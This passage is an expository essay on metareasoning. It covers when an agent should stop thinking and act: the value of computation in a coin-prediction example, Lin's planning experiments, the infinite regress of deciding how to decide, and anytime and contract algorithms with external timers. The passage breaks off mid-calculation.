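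The simulated coin with a uniform prior does have a fixed limit on the number of tosses. When heads and tails are level after n tosses, one more toss is worth 1/(n + 3). When one side leads, one more toss adds nothing by itself. Once 1/(n + 3) has fallen to c, the cost of a toss, no later toss will be worth more than c by itself, and Hay and colleagues prove that stopping is then the best policy. Their limit for problems of this kind, converted to the coin's payoffs, is 1/c − 3 tosses, or 97 at c = 0.01.

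The two problems differ in how much the agent can still learn after a tie. In the two-option example, a tie always restores the original uncertainty. With the uniform prior, a tie after many tosses is strong evidence that the coin is nearly fair, so the agent can learn less from further tosses.

The true maximum for the coin at this cost is 29 tosses, well under 97, because the agent stops sooner when one side leads by one than when the sides are tied. After 29 tosses one side must be ahead. Another toss could at best produce a tie, which would take a further toss to break, and the two tosses are no longer worth their cost. Callaway and colleagues also happen to cap deliberation at 29 tosses, so their cap makes no difference at c = 0.01.

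### Looking only one step ahead

Finding the best continuation can take a lot of work, so many programs value each computation as if it were the last. Researchers call this rule myopic or greedy. It stops too early in the coin example.

As the first section showed, predicting is worth 1/3 after one toss and still 1/3 on average after two, so the short-sighted agent refuses to pay for the second toss and predicts. But suppose that the agent makes a second toss, and then a third only if the second produces a tie. The second toss agrees with the first with probability 2/3, and predicting is then worth 1/2. Otherwise the agent tosses again, and predicting is worth 1/5 whichever way the coin lands. The average is

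2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/5 = 1/3 + 1/15.

The plan gains 1/15, minus c for the second toss and, one time in three, another c. These deductions average 4c/3, so the plan is worthwhile whenever c is below 0.05. At c = 0.01, the short-sighted agent stops after one toss with 0.323, about a fifth less than the 0.405 it could have had.

According to Callaway and colleagues, the short-sighted rule is best when each computation improves the decision less than the one before. It fails when computations are useful only in combination. In their example, an emergency manager runs simulations of an approaching tornado to decide whether to evacuate a city. One reassuring simulation may not be enough to call off the evacuation, even if two would be.

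Hay and colleagues prove that whenever an agent following the short-sighted rule would think, an agent following the best policy would think too. So an agent that applies the rule with correct estimates may act too soon, but it won't think for longer than it should.

How much the error matters depends on the problem. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald call the assumption that each step is the last "untenable in general", yet an Othello program built on it soundly beat a standard alpha-beta search. The program examined significantly fewer positions than its opponent and judged them in the same way. Hay and colleagues found a clearer weakness in a simulated choice among 25 options. The short-sighted agent soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice, so it gained little when the penalty for each simulation was lowered.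 Their "blinkered" rule, which takes into account any number of further simulations of a single option, did significantly better than every other rule they tried.

They also tried a stopping rule in Go on a small 9×9 board. Their program stopped simulating when its estimate of what another simulation could add fell below one millionth, and it saved the unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against a version that used UCT, a standard search method. The program also chose more carefully which moves to simulate, so its advantage wasn't due only to stopping early. The advantage was greatest with a moderate number of simulations. With too few, stopping early led to poor moves, and with very many, the saved simulations added little to later moves.

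### When the world moves while the agent thinks

The coin doesn't change while the agent thinks about it, but Lin's decision problem also covers agents like the rover, whose surroundings may change while they think. Each state is a pair (s, χ), where s is the state of the world and χ is the state of the planner. If the agent acts, the world changes and the planner stays paused. If it thinks, the planner runs for one more step, and the world changes as it would if the agent did nothing.

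Both choices have a cost, which can vary from place to place, and the agent tries to reach a goal at the lowest expected total cost. Because the numbers are costs, the value of computation is

cost of acting now − cost of thinking now,

where each term includes all the costs that follow if the agent chooses as well as possible afterwards. If acting now leads to a total of 120 and thinking first leads to 112, the value of computation is 8 and the agent should think.

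Lin starts from a class of planning problems in which some policy is certain to reach the goal from anywhere, and any policy that may never reach it has an infinite cost. An agent that thinks forever behaves like one that idles forever, and each thought costs exactly as much as idling does. It never reaches the goal, so its cost is infinite. If the planner eventually finishes and its plan works, the agent could instead wait for the plan and follow it to the goal at a finite expected cost, so the best policy never thinks forever.

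The conclusion depends on the assumption that the agent cannot idle forever without penalty. A rover that could park indefinitely without penalty would fall outside this class of problems. One of the paper's proofs requires some thinking without penalty. To satisfy the assumption, Lin has to use a chain of states that each allow one such thought before moving the agent on, so that the agent cannot keep thinking this way indefinitely.

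Lin's definition also covers discounted problems, but the argument about infinite cost doesn't apply to them. If idling costs 1 per step and γ = 0.95, idling forever costs 20 in total. Reaching the goal in ten moves that cost 11 each comes to about 88 after discounting. An agent that gains nothing at the goal except an end to its costs is therefore right, by its own standard, to stay where it is.

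The definition assumes that the agent knows how the world responds to its actions. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) extends this kind of problem to an agent that has to learn this as it goes. The agent's beliefs about how the world responds become part of the state, so it can calculate how those beliefs would change even though it doesn't know how the world works.

### Lin's rule in practice

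Solving Lin's problem exactly takes more computation than solving the original planning problem, so the paper tests an approximate, short-sighted rule. The rule assumes the agent will never think again after the current step, even though the agent decides at every step whether to think more and may well do so.

The planner, called Bounded RTDP, simulates trips to the goal. For each action, it keeps an upper bound on the cost of reaching the goal starting with that action, and it recommends the action with the lowest bound. More simulation lowers the bounds. The rule predicts the effect of another round of simulation by assuming that each bound will fall by some fraction of its last fall. It uses the same fraction for every action and treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

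Suppose the bound is 50 for going left and 52 for going right, and the last round of thinking lowered them by 2 and 6. If the next falls are more than half as large, right's bound will drop below left's. If they are just as large, the bounds will be 48 for left and 46 for right, so switching to right will save 2. The average saving is 0.5, counting the cases in which the agent doesn't switch as zero. If the agent stays where it is while it thinks, another round is worthwhile when it costs less than 0.5.

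The rule can't make this calculation where the planner has no record of a previous fall, so the agent always thinks for another round there.

Lin tested the rule on a 100×100 grid with winds, in four versions:

- In *Stochastic*, the agent moves 11 cells at a time and the wind pushes it 10 cells, but only when it moves. The wind blows against the agent in the column that leads straight to the goal, and helps it almost everywhere else. The obvious route is therefore very slow. Lin varied the cost of thinking and the cost of acting separately, from 1 to 15.
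- *Traps* has the same winds, but thinking and acting each cost 100 at the starting point, against 10 and 11 elsewhere.
- In *DynamicNOP-1*, the wind also carries the agent along while it thinks. Winds along the bottom and right-hand edges lead to the goal, and the winds everywhere else mostly blow away from it.
- *DynamicNOP-2* adds a helpful wind along the top edge, which gives a stray agent another way back.

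For each version, Lin compared the expected cost of the agent's initial policy with that of the best possible policy. The ratio between them is an upper limit on what good decisions about thinking could gain, because the best policy's expected cost doesn't include the cost of finding it.

| Version | Initial policy | Best policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stochastic*, varying the cost of thinking | 1,089 | 104 | 10.5 |
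| *Stochastic*, varying the cost of acting | 767 | 68 | 11.3 |
| *Traps* | 979 | 114 | 8.6 |
| *DynamicNOP-1* | 251 | 66 | 3.8 |
| *DynamicNOP-2* | 119 | 66 | 1.8 |

Lin compared the rule with agents that never planned, agents that planned for a fixed number of rounds at the start and then only acted, and agents that planned at each step with a fixed probability. Another agent planned only when it had no record of how its bounds had changed. The full rule also plans in those cases, so comparing it with this agent shows how much the estimate of the value of computation contributes. Each method ran 1,000 times in each condition, with each run ending when the agent reached the goal.

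In *Stochastic*, the rule beat every alternative at every cost setting, even though Lin ran the alternatives at their best settings. A fixed number of rounds can work well, but the right number depends on the costs, and the agent doesn't know it beforehand. A variant that treated the falls in the different bounds as independent did worse than the rule. Lin had expected it to overestimate the value of thinking.

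*Traps* shows why it matters where the agent thinks. Agents that could plan only at the start did very badly, because each round of planning there carried a penalty of 100. The agent using Lin's rule planned for one round there, then moved to a place with a smaller penalty and continued planning.

*DynamicNOP-1* is the version in which Lin's rule gained little. The near-optimal approach was to think for one to three rounds at the start and never again. The agent using the rule did well in many runs, but in some it thought for a little too long and the wind carried it into a place it had never planned for. It had no record of earlier bounds there, so it had to think. While it thought, the wind carried it into another unfamiliar place, where it had to think again.

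This comes close to endless deliberation in an agent whose rule was designed to prevent it. Lin's proof applies to the best policy, and this agent only approximates that policy. The agent kept thinking because it was instructed to think whenever it had no estimate of whether thought was worthwhile. An instruction to act in those cases would have broken the cycle, but the agent would then have followed a poor initial policy in places where some thought might have helped.

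The rule did much better in *DynamicNOP-2*, even though the table shows less room for improvement there. The extra wind made it easier to recover after thinking for too long. Lin also tried looking more than one round ahead, but the predictions became less accurate with each round and the results were poor. Looking further ahead helps only if the agent can predict its own thinking well enough.

### Learning when to stop

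An agent can also learn a stopping rule from experience. Callaway and colleagues use two bounds on the benefit of a computation, before its cost, that are easier to calculate than the benefit itself. The lower bound is the benefit of doing that one computation and then acting, and the upper bound is the benefit of knowing everything relevant. After one simulated toss, these are 0 and 1/6. Their program scores each computation by a weighted mixture of such figures, minus a multiple of the cost, and adjusts the weights by trial and error to maximize its reward after costs.

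On the coin-like prediction problem, the learned rule came within 5.2% of the best possible result at every cost tested, and did 20% better on average than the short-sighted rule. When the mixture was fitted directly to the exact value of computation, most of the weight fell on the value of perfect information at a cost of 0.001 per step, and all of it fell on the value of one more step at a cost of 0.1. This agrees with the calculation above, in which looking past the second toss stops being worthwhile at a cost of 0.05.

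In the next test, the agent had two to five options to choose from and could perform at most 24 computations. The best policy earned 0.660 on average, the learned rule 0.654, and the short-sighted rule 0.60. Always deliberating as long as possible earned 0.20. In a planning problem with several moves, the learned rule earned 0.392 per move and the short-sighted rule 0.307. Full deliberation earned −1.74, which is worse than choosing moves blindly.

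The designers of these rules still decide which quantities the agent should look at. In *Dynamic Thinker*, Wang leaves more for the agent to learn. Thinker, an earlier program, explores a tree of possible moves for a fixed number of steps before each real move. Wang adds a "stop search" action and, for each step, subtracts a small penalty from the agent's reward. The agent learns when to stop in the same way that it learns which moves to make.

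Wang trained the program to pack a knapsack with the most valuable combination of items, choosing one at a time from nine. One version of the task gave no bonus for an optimal packing, and the others gave a bonus of 1 or 2. The table compares the scores, including penalties, of the learned rule and the best fixed search length in some of the tests.

| Bonus | Penalty per step | Learned stopping: score | Average steps | Best fixed length: score | Steps |
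|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0005 | 0.960 | 4.5 | 0.948 | 9 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.938 | 7.2 | 1.933 | 13 |
| 1 | 0.008 | 1.212 | 3.8 | 1.600 | 9 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.672 | 19.8 | 2.767 | 19 |
| 2 | 0.0005 | 2.789 | 9.8 | 2.731 | 19 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 2.108 | 7.3 | 2.389 | 9 |

With moderate penalties, the learned rule usually scored higher with far less search. Without a bonus, the agent learned not to search before choosing the first item and to search more as the knapsack filled. With a bonus of 2, one bad early choice could forfeit the bonus, so the agent often used all 20 allowed search steps at the start.

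The learned rule was less reliable at the extremes. At a penalty of 0.008, it stopped too early in both bonus tasks and did worse than a fixed length. With no penalty and a bonus of 2, it used nearly all of its 20 steps but scored lower than it did with a small penalty, when it searched half as much. So in this task a small penalty improved the agent's choices as well as saving time. With no penalty and a bonus of 1, the agent stopped after about 7 steps. Wang notes that a discount factor can itself act as a penalty on search, which may be part of the reason. These are small puzzles, and there is no proof that a learned rule will stop sensibly in a situation unlike its training.

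### Fredkin's paradox

The physicist Edward Fredkin pointed out that the more equally attractive two options seem, the harder it is to choose between them and the less the choice matters. An agent that thinks until one option is clearly ahead may therefore spend the most time on its least important decisions. If the options are exactly equal, it may never finish.

The value of computation resolves the paradox by measuring what more thought would gain instead of how hard the choice is. Suppose the agent has simulated 98 tosses and 49 came up heads. With the extra one in each count, heads and tails stand at 50 each, so the agent is as unsure which side to predict as it was at the start. But one more toss is now worth only 1/101, compared with 1/3 for the first. If each toss costs 0.01, that is slightly less than the cost, so the agent should guess. It will be right only about half the time,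 but the tosses have shown that neither prediction is likely to be much better than the other.

To decide whether to keep thinking, the agent must distinguish options that are nearly equal from options that only look that way because it knows so little. The party host prefers indoors to outdoors by only 0.01, yet he should be willing to give up as much as 0.26 for a perfect forecast. But an agent should give up almost nothing for more thought about a coin that has come up heads 49 times in 98.

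## The cost of deciding how long to think

An agent also has to think to tell these two cases apart. The stopping rule for the coin came from a calculation over every combination of heads and tails the agent might reach, and the expected net gain of 0.405 doesn't account for the effort of that calculation. An agent that had to do the calculation itself would first need to know whether it was worth doing.

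### The regress

The problem builds up in steps:

1. Thinking is costly, so the agent needs a rule for when to stop.
2. Applying the rule takes computation, for example to estimate what another toss would add, and this is costly too.
3. So the agent needs a second rule for how much to spend on applying the first. The second rule also takes computation, which calls for a third, and so on.

In 1967, the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that expected utility theory requires someone betting on a remote digit of π to calculate the digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?" (quoted in Lipman, 1991, *How to Decide How to Decide How to*).

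Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, express the regress in symbols. An agent that finds it too costly to maximize its utility U can maximize U − C instead, where C is the cost of evaluating its options. But maximizing U − C has its own cost, C′, which the agent has left out. If it subtracts C′ as well, it leaves out the cost of maximizing U − C − C′, and so on. They conclude that no agent can fully account for its own deliberation costs.

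People stop deliberating at some point in everyday life. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Hanti Lin takes the problem to be explaining why it is rational to stop there.

A theory can involve an infinite regress and still be acceptable. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, gives the example of game theory, which often assumes that each player knows the rules, knows that the others know them, and so on without end. Nobody rejects game theory for that reason. Mongin calls a regress harmless if it converges and vicious if it does not. For an agent deciding how long to think, we can ask whether the total cost of all the levels converges and whether the resulting decision does too.

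### When the costs converge

Suppose the first level of deciding how long to think costs 0.01, the same as one toss of the simulated coin. The total across all levels depends on how the cost changes from one level to the next.

| Cost of each further level | First 10 levels | First 100 levels | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the cost of the level before | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 divided by the number of the level | 0.029 | 0.052 | no limit |
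| 0.01 every time | 0.10 | 1.00 | no limit |
| A tenth more than the level before | 0.16 | 1,378 | no limit |

Simulated tosses can add at most 0.5 to the worth of a prediction. If each level costs half as much as the one before, the total cost stays within 0.5 however many levels the agent uses. If every level costs 0.01, the total reaches 0.5 at the fiftieth level. The second row shows that costs can shrink towards zero too slowly to keep the total within 0.5. In that row the total takes 12,367 levels to pass 0.1, but it grows without limit.

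Exact metareasoning probably belongs in the last row. Ortega and colleagues point out that each level's problem is typically harder than the one below it, and Lin also expects each level to take more computation than the last. For the computation to shrink from one level to the next, the agent has to settle for rougher answers as it goes up. It might spend a minute on the tosses, a second on deciding whether to spend the minute, and no time on deciding whether to spend the second.

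Even if the total is finite, an agent that must settle each level before the one below it can't start, because there is no top level. Mongin replies that the levels need not be stages that anyone goes through, and that even if they were, infinitely many could fit into a finite time if each were short enough. The second reply fails for a real computer, where every step takes some minimum time.

### When the decision does not settle

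Mongin's main example is a firm that must choose how much to produce. The right choice depends on the wage, and the firm pays programmers that same wage to work out the right choice. Suppose the firm should hire 8 workers when the wage is low and 5 when it is high. A rule that covers both cases maximizes profit if we leave out the programmers' pay.

At the next level the firm counts that cost. Mongin assumes that a rule costs more the more different decisions it contains. When the wage is low, "always hire 8" earns the same profit as the full rule and costs less, so the firm should have used it. When the wage is high, it should have used "always hire 5". But a rule that picks between these two also contains two different decisions, so a simpler rule beats it at the level above, and the regress continues without end.

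Mongin concludes that optimizing can be irrational, because the optimizing principle gives a different answer when the firm applies it to its own way of deciding. The model simplifies a more abstract framework in Mongin and Walliser's *Infinite Regressions in the Optimizing Theory of Decision* (1988).

The example is weaker than it seems, because if all the one-decision rules cost the same, the firm hires 8 workers at the low wage however many levels it considers, and only the rule changes from level to level. Mongin also accepts that the result depends on the wage affecting the costs at every level, and offers it as an argument, not an impossibility theorem.

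### How hard optimal metareasoning is

Lin proves that finding the best policy for when to think and when to act is at most polynomially harder than running the planner. If the planner takes n steps, the work of finding that policy grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Exponential growth, such as 2^n, would soon make the computation impractical.

The procedure in the proof runs the planner until it finishes and records every state it passes through. It then pairs each planner state with each state of the world and solves the resulting problem by a standard method. On a grid of 10,000 cells, a planner that ran for a million steps would produce ten billion pairs. Lin also proves that the problem is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time, so using many processors in parallel probably wouldn't make solving it dramatically faster.

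Although the first result sounds encouraging, Lin calls optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical", for three reasons:

- It costs appreciably more than solving the planning problem, so the agent has to divide its time between planning and metareasoning. That is a new metareasoning problem, and the regress begins again.
- The method in the proof may solve the planning problem on the way. By the time the agent could work out how long to plan, it would already have the finished plan. There may be a method that avoids this, but Lin can't guarantee one without further assumptions about the planner.
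- The proof assumes that the agent knows in advance how its planner will progress. Without that knowledge it would have to learn this by trial and error, which is harder still.

Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* studies simpler problems that most metareasoning systems would have to solve as special cases. In each, the agent has a fixed amount of time to think and must decide how to use it.

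The first problem is how to divide the time among several tasks. A newspaper has to plan delivery routes in three cities between midnight and 5 am, and it knows exactly how much it would save by working on each city's routes for any length of time. The most it can save in five hours is 2.5, by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. One more hour would change the whole schedule, because the newspaper should then spend all six hours on the third city and save 4.

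Conitzer and Sandholm show that this problem is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The problem becomes easy if each further hour on a task always adds less than the hour before. But many programs have a setup phase that produces nothing, and some speed up again when they switch to a new method.

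In the second problem, the agent must choose one of several options and can evaluate only some of them first. For example, a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper, each at a different site, or not dig. Finding gold is worth 5 but has a probability of 1/8. Silver is worth 3 and copper 2, each with a probability of 1/2, and not digging is worth 1. The silver test takes three units of time and the other two take two units each. With five units, the robot should test for silver first. If the test is positive, it should then test for gold, which is worth more, and otherwise for copper. Deciding which option to evaluate first is NP-hard (at least as hard as an NP-complete problem), even if each option allows only one test with two possible results and is worth −1, 0 or 1.

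In the third problem, the agent must find out which of several situations it is in. A robot comes to a gap in the floor that may be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. It gains 2 by descending a staircase and 1 by jumping a hole, but a wrong guess destroys it, so it will walk away for 0 unless it is certain. It can ask whether it is indoors, whether a dropped object hits the ground, and whether there is a way around the gap. With time for two questions, it should drop the object first. If it hears a sound, it should then ask whether it is indoors, and otherwise whether there is a way around. This plan has an expected reward of 5/12, compared with 1/3 for starting with either of the other questions.

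This problem is NP-hard even when the situation determines the answer to every question. If chance also affects the answers, the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. The agent has to plan for every sequence of answers, as in a game against an opponent who moves at random.

These results concern the worst cases, and many actual cases may be easy. Conitzer and Sandholm don't intend them as an argument against metareasoning. The time limit keeps these agents from thinking forever, but using the time well is hard. The results don't cover agents for whom thinking has a cost but no limit, such as the agent with the coin.

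### Hypotheses the agent has not thought of

All of these agents can at least list the possible results of a computation, but an agent that expands its model can't. The party host can't work out the value of remembering the porch without first thinking of it.

He can still set aside some probability in advance for "something I haven't thought of". He can also look at his record. If his last twenty ideas about parties improved his plans by 0.001 on average, and he loses 0.01 by thinking of each one, he has a reason to stop. But the record is a poor guide if the next idea is unlike the earlier ones.

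The bound of R/c steps from the previous section also helps. The host expects 0.61 from the indoor party, and no party can be worth more than 1, so if his estimate is sound, he can expect new details to add at most 0.39 in total. At 0.01 each, he shouldn't plan to look for more than 39 on average. He doesn't need a list of the details to use this bound, but he has to assume that his scale covers outcomes he has never imagined. The bound is also only a maximum, and he may do better to stop long before reaching it.

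Once the host has thought of a new possibility, he has to fit it in with his old beliefs. One simple rule, which economists who study growing awareness call reverse Bayesianism, is to keep the old probabilities in the same proportion. If he gives sunshine 0.6 and rain 0.4, and then thinks of snow and gives it 0.1, sunshine falls to 0.54 and rain to 0.36, still in the ratio 3 to 2. The rule does not determine how much probability snow should get, and he can't use it until he has thought of snow.

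The rule can also give the wrong answer when the new possibility affects how likely the old ones are. Suppose the host gave sunshine a probability of 0.6 because his barometer was high, then realizes that the barometer may be broken. If he gives that a probability of 0.2, and expects sunshine half the time without a working barometer, his probability of sunshine should fall to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.58. The ratio between his probabilities of sunshine and rain has changed, although he has made no new observation.

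### A cheap rule at the top

The simplest way to end the regress is to give the agent a fixed rule that it applies without asking whether the rule is worth applying. Mongin gives the example of a firm that optimizes up to some level and follows a fixed routine above it, so the sequence of rules settles immediately.

In the coin example, an agent that always tosses five times expects 0.379, only 0.026 less than with the best rule. It doesn't need to know that five is the best fixed number, because any number from three to nine gives at least 0.36. To find the best rule, the agent has to work out what to do for 465 combinations of heads and tails, even if it already knows that it should stop by the 29th toss. If each combination cost a tenth as much as a toss, the calculation would cost 0.465, which is more than the agent can expect to gain from the prediction. The calculation would be worth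 doing only if the agent could use the result for about eighteen predictions, gaining 0.026 on each.

But Mongin accepts that fixed rules can be grossly inefficient. A fixed instruction sometimes kept Lin's agent thinking while the wind carried it off course. Working out whether a rule suits the problem also takes thought.

### Lipman's fixed point

Lipman tries to show that the regress does no harm to a theory of agents that optimize. He imagines an agent who can take either $100 or a prize that depends on a 500-digit number. The prize is nothing if the number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent knows these terms but not whether the number is prime, so he considers both outcomes possible.

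The agent can choose a prize at once or try to test the number on a computer. If he isn't sure the computer can do this, he might first buy a book of algorithms. Each new option adds uncertainty, and with it more options for reducing that uncertainty. Lipman asks whether this process can lead to a complete list, one that already contains every way of reducing the agent's uncertainty about the options on it. Such a list is a fixed point, because repeating the process adds no new options.

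Adding one level after another, even infinitely many, isn't always enough to reach a fixed point. A procedure that performs one computation from the first level, one from the second, and so on belongs to no finite level, so a list of all the finite levels doesn't include it. Lipman therefore continues the sequence past all the finite levels. He proves that a long enough sequence reaches a fixed point if there is some limit, possibly an infinite one, on how many aspects of the agent's uncertainty a single computation can depend on.

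The theorist, not the agent, goes through this sequence to describe the options as the agent sees them. Lipman then assumes that the agent takes whichever option looks best to it. Its perceptions may be badly wrong, but there is no further level from which to question the choice.

The proof doesn't show how to construct the list, and it takes the agent's perceptions as given. It also doesn't guarantee that he will act, because Lipman allows procedures that compute forever, and one of these may look best if the agent loses nothing by thinking. An infinite list may also have no best option, as with the ever-better wine. Even with the complete list, the agent can't resolve all of his uncertainty, because no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself.

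New hypotheses cause a further difficulty because they can change how the agent views the options he already had. Lipman requires that adding options leave the agent's view of the old ones unchanged, which is reasonable because the theorist adds them. But when the host himself thinks of the broken barometer, his view of the outdoor party changes.

Lipman and Mongin reach opposite conclusions partly because they ask different questions. Lipman asks whether a theorist can consistently describe a limited agent as optimizing, and Mongin asks whether the agent's way of deciding would survive if the agent applied his own principle to it. A theorist could consistently describe an agent as optimizing even if the agent had no practical way to decide when to stop.

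### Taking the first good enough option

Herbert Simon's answer was satisficing, which means accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. The agent sets an aspiration level, inspects options one at a time and takes the first that meets that level. Because it judges each option only against the aspiration level, it doesn't have to compare all the options, as it would to identify the best.

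Ortega and colleagues simulate this with a million policies whose utilities are the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. Their agent inspects policies at random and accepts each with a probability that depends on its utility. If it instead accepted any policy with a utility of at least 0.9, about one in twenty would qualify, so it would inspect about 20 on average. With a cutoff of 0.99, it would inspect about 200. These averages would be about the same with a billion policies if the same share qualified. To be sure of finding the best of a million policies, the agent would have to inspect all of them.

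But the agent still needs an aspiration level. If the level is too low, the agent accepts a poor option, and if no option can meet it, the agent never accepts one. Choosing the level well is a decision about how long to search, so the regress returns. The agent could lower its aspirations as it searches, but then it would have to decide how quickly. Mongin remarks that Simon never discussed the regress.

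### Leaving the choice to the designer

Bounded optimality requires the agent's program to be optimal, rather than its actions. Ortega and colleagues credit the idea to a 1995 paper by Russell and Subramanian, and describe it as a limit on the complexity of the programs that may carry out the policy. The designer looks for the best program the agent's machine can run, and the agent then simply runs it.

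For the coin, a program that worked out the exact rule before each prediction would have an expected value of 0.405 − 0.465 = −0.06, which is worse than guessing. One that always tossed five times would average 0.379. One with the exact rule already stored would average nearly 0.405, because looking up an entry takes very little work. The designer should therefore store the rule in the program if there is room for it. Calculating the rule in advance makes sense when many agents will use it, or one agent will use it many times.

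However, the designer also has limited time and has to decide how long to look for a better program. The regress can therefore still keep the designer from finishing, even though it no longer keeps the agent from acting. There may be far too many programs to compare, and Conitzer and Sandholm's problems are just as hard for a designer as for an agent. The designer can also leave out a hypothesis that nobody has thought of yet.

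### Judging the agent over time

Some researchers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of reasoning and agency, doubt that we should judge an agent by single decisions. An agent that can't work out everything that follows from its beliefs can't be expected to get any particular decision right, including the decision to stop thinking. But we can reasonably expect it to improve with experience. On this view, an agent that stops too late hasn't acted irrationally if it learns to stop sooner next time, and it never has to justify its stopping rule through a higher level of deliberation.

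Others object that real agents are finite and sometimes have only one chance. A promise of long-run improvement doesn't help a rover that the first sandstorm destroys. The standard also has to measure how well the agent acts if it is to exclude endless deliberation, because a rover that stayed parked and thought forever might have better beliefs every day.

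## Interrupting deliberation from outside

The rover's designers can fit a timer that stops the planner and makes the rover carry out whatever plan it has, so they don't have to rely on the rover to stop thinking by itself. (Developers do something similar when they cap the length of a language model's reasoning.) The timer doesn't estimate what another thought would be worth, so it adds no further level to the regress. It also stops a planner that hangs, which a stopping rule inside the planner can't do. But it may go off at any moment, even halfway through a change to the rover's model, so the rover has to be ready for an interruption at any point.

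### What the agent needs

The agent needs a default action from the start, in case the timer goes off before any thinking has finished. It needs to store its best plan so far and replace that plan only with a better one. Its model also has to stay consistent if the timer interrupts an expansion.

```
state ← (starting model, default action)

PLANNER
repeat:
    (model, best) ← state
    draft     ← a copy of model
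    expand or refine draft
    candidate ← a plan worked out from draft
    if draft rates candidate above best:
        state ← (draft, candidate)
    else:
        state ← (draft, best)

TIMER, running separately
when time is up:
    stop the planner
    (model, best) ← state
    carry out best
```

The planner works on a copy, then replaces the old model and plan together in one indivisible step, so an interruption leaves either the complete old pair or the complete new one.

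Without the copy, an interruption can lead the party host to the wrong choice. Suppose he is splitting "rain", which has a probability of 0.4, into drizzle and downpour at 0.2 each. If the timer goes off after he has added the two new entries but before he has deleted the old one, his probabilities add up to 1.4. Counting the rain twice raises the value of the indoor party from 0.61 to about 0.88 and leaves the outdoor party at 0.62, so he goes indoors, although the finished model slightly favours outdoors.

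The planner also has to rate the stored plan again with the new model. Suppose a rover's stored route scored 80 on the old map. The new map shows a cliff across that route, and the best detour scores 60. If the planner compared 60 with the old 80, it would keep the route over the cliff.

The default action should suit the situation in which the timer is likely to go off. For a rover in the path of a storm, "drive to the nearest shelter" is a better default than "stay where you are".

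The timer has to run separately because a planner that hangs would never reach a check inside its own loop. In their experiments for *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein use one process to solve the problem and a parallel process to determine when to stop it.

### Anytime algorithms

The planner above is an anytime algorithm, because it has a usable answer whenever the timer stops it. *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (Hansen and Zilberstein, 2001) credits the term to Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy, and notes that Horvitz developed essentially the same idea under the name "flexible computation". *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) recommends such algorithms for problems where computing the best answer is infeasible or not worthwhile.

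Suppose the rover must photograph five rocks that lie 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 km along a straight ridge. It starts at 0 km and by default visits them in the order on its list, which is 4, 1, 5, 2, 3. The planner finds the best order by trial and error. Each second it tries one change to the stored order and keeps the result only if the route is shorter. It first tries swapping each pair of neighbours in the order. When a whole pass of swaps brings no improvement, it tries reversing stretches of three rocks and then of four, and returns to swaps after any success.

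| After second | Stored order | Length of route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 1, 5, 2, 3 | 15 km |
| 1 | 1, 4, 5, 2, 3 | 9 km |
| 4 | 1, 4, 5, 3, 2 | 8 km |
| 13 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 | 6 km |
| 17 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 km |

The rover drives 9 km if the timer goes off after 2 seconds, 8 km after 10 seconds, 6 km after 15 seconds, and 5 km after 20 seconds. During the fifth second, the planner is trying a 14 km order. If the timer went off then, a rover that used the order being tried would drive 14 km, while one that used the best order stored so far would drive 8 km.

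A performance profile gives the expected quality of an algorithm's answer for each running time. One example is the table in the second section, which gives the value of a prediction after 1, 3, 5 and more simulated tosses. For the rocks, the average route over all 120 possible starting orders is 11 km before any planning and 10 km after one second. Hansen and Zilberstein use a more detailed version, which gives the probability of each quality level after each running time.

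The profile is an average, so it can mislead us about a particular problem. The route in the table shortened from 15 km to 9 km in the first second, but from the profile we would expect a saving of only 1 km. Svegliato and colleagues list this among several drawbacks. Compiling a profile also often means solving more than a thousand problems to completion, which can take days or weeks, and engineers must recompile it if they change the algorithm, the problem or the machine.

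It can also be hard to tell how good the current answer is. The planner can compute that its route is 8 km long, but not how much shorter a route could be. Hansen and Zilberstein point out that the shortest tour might be 100 in one problem and 250 in another, so the length of the current tour is weak evidence of how much it can still be improved. A lower bound on the length can help. The farthest rock is 5 km away, so no route can be shorter than 5 km, and a planner given this bound can stop as soon as it finds a route of that length.

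### Contract algorithms

Some planners are contract algorithms, which have to know in advance how long they can run. For example, a planner might divide the rover's map into squares, sized so that the calculation just fits the time available. If it has a minute, it uses small squares, and if it is interrupted after 50 seconds, it may have no route at all. *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) notes that contract algorithms are often easier to design and maintain than interruptible ones, but may have trouble using the extra time if the deadline is extended.

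An agent can make a contract algorithm interruptible by running it repeatedly, with more time for each run, and keeping the result of the last completed run. Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein proposed in 1991 that each run last twice as long as the one before. Runs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds finish at seconds 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31. The worst time for an interruption is just before a run finishes, because the agent has used nearly all of that run's time but doesn't yet have its result.

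| Interrupted just before second | Longest finished run | Time spent ÷ length of that run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 second | 3 |
| 7 | 2 seconds | 3.5 |
| 15 | 4 seconds | 3.75 |
| 31 | 8 seconds | 3.875 |
| 63 | 16 seconds | 3.94 |

In general, when the longest finished run lasted 2^k seconds, the next run lasts 2^(k+1) seconds and finishes at second 2^(k+2) − 1. The ratio just before it finishes is

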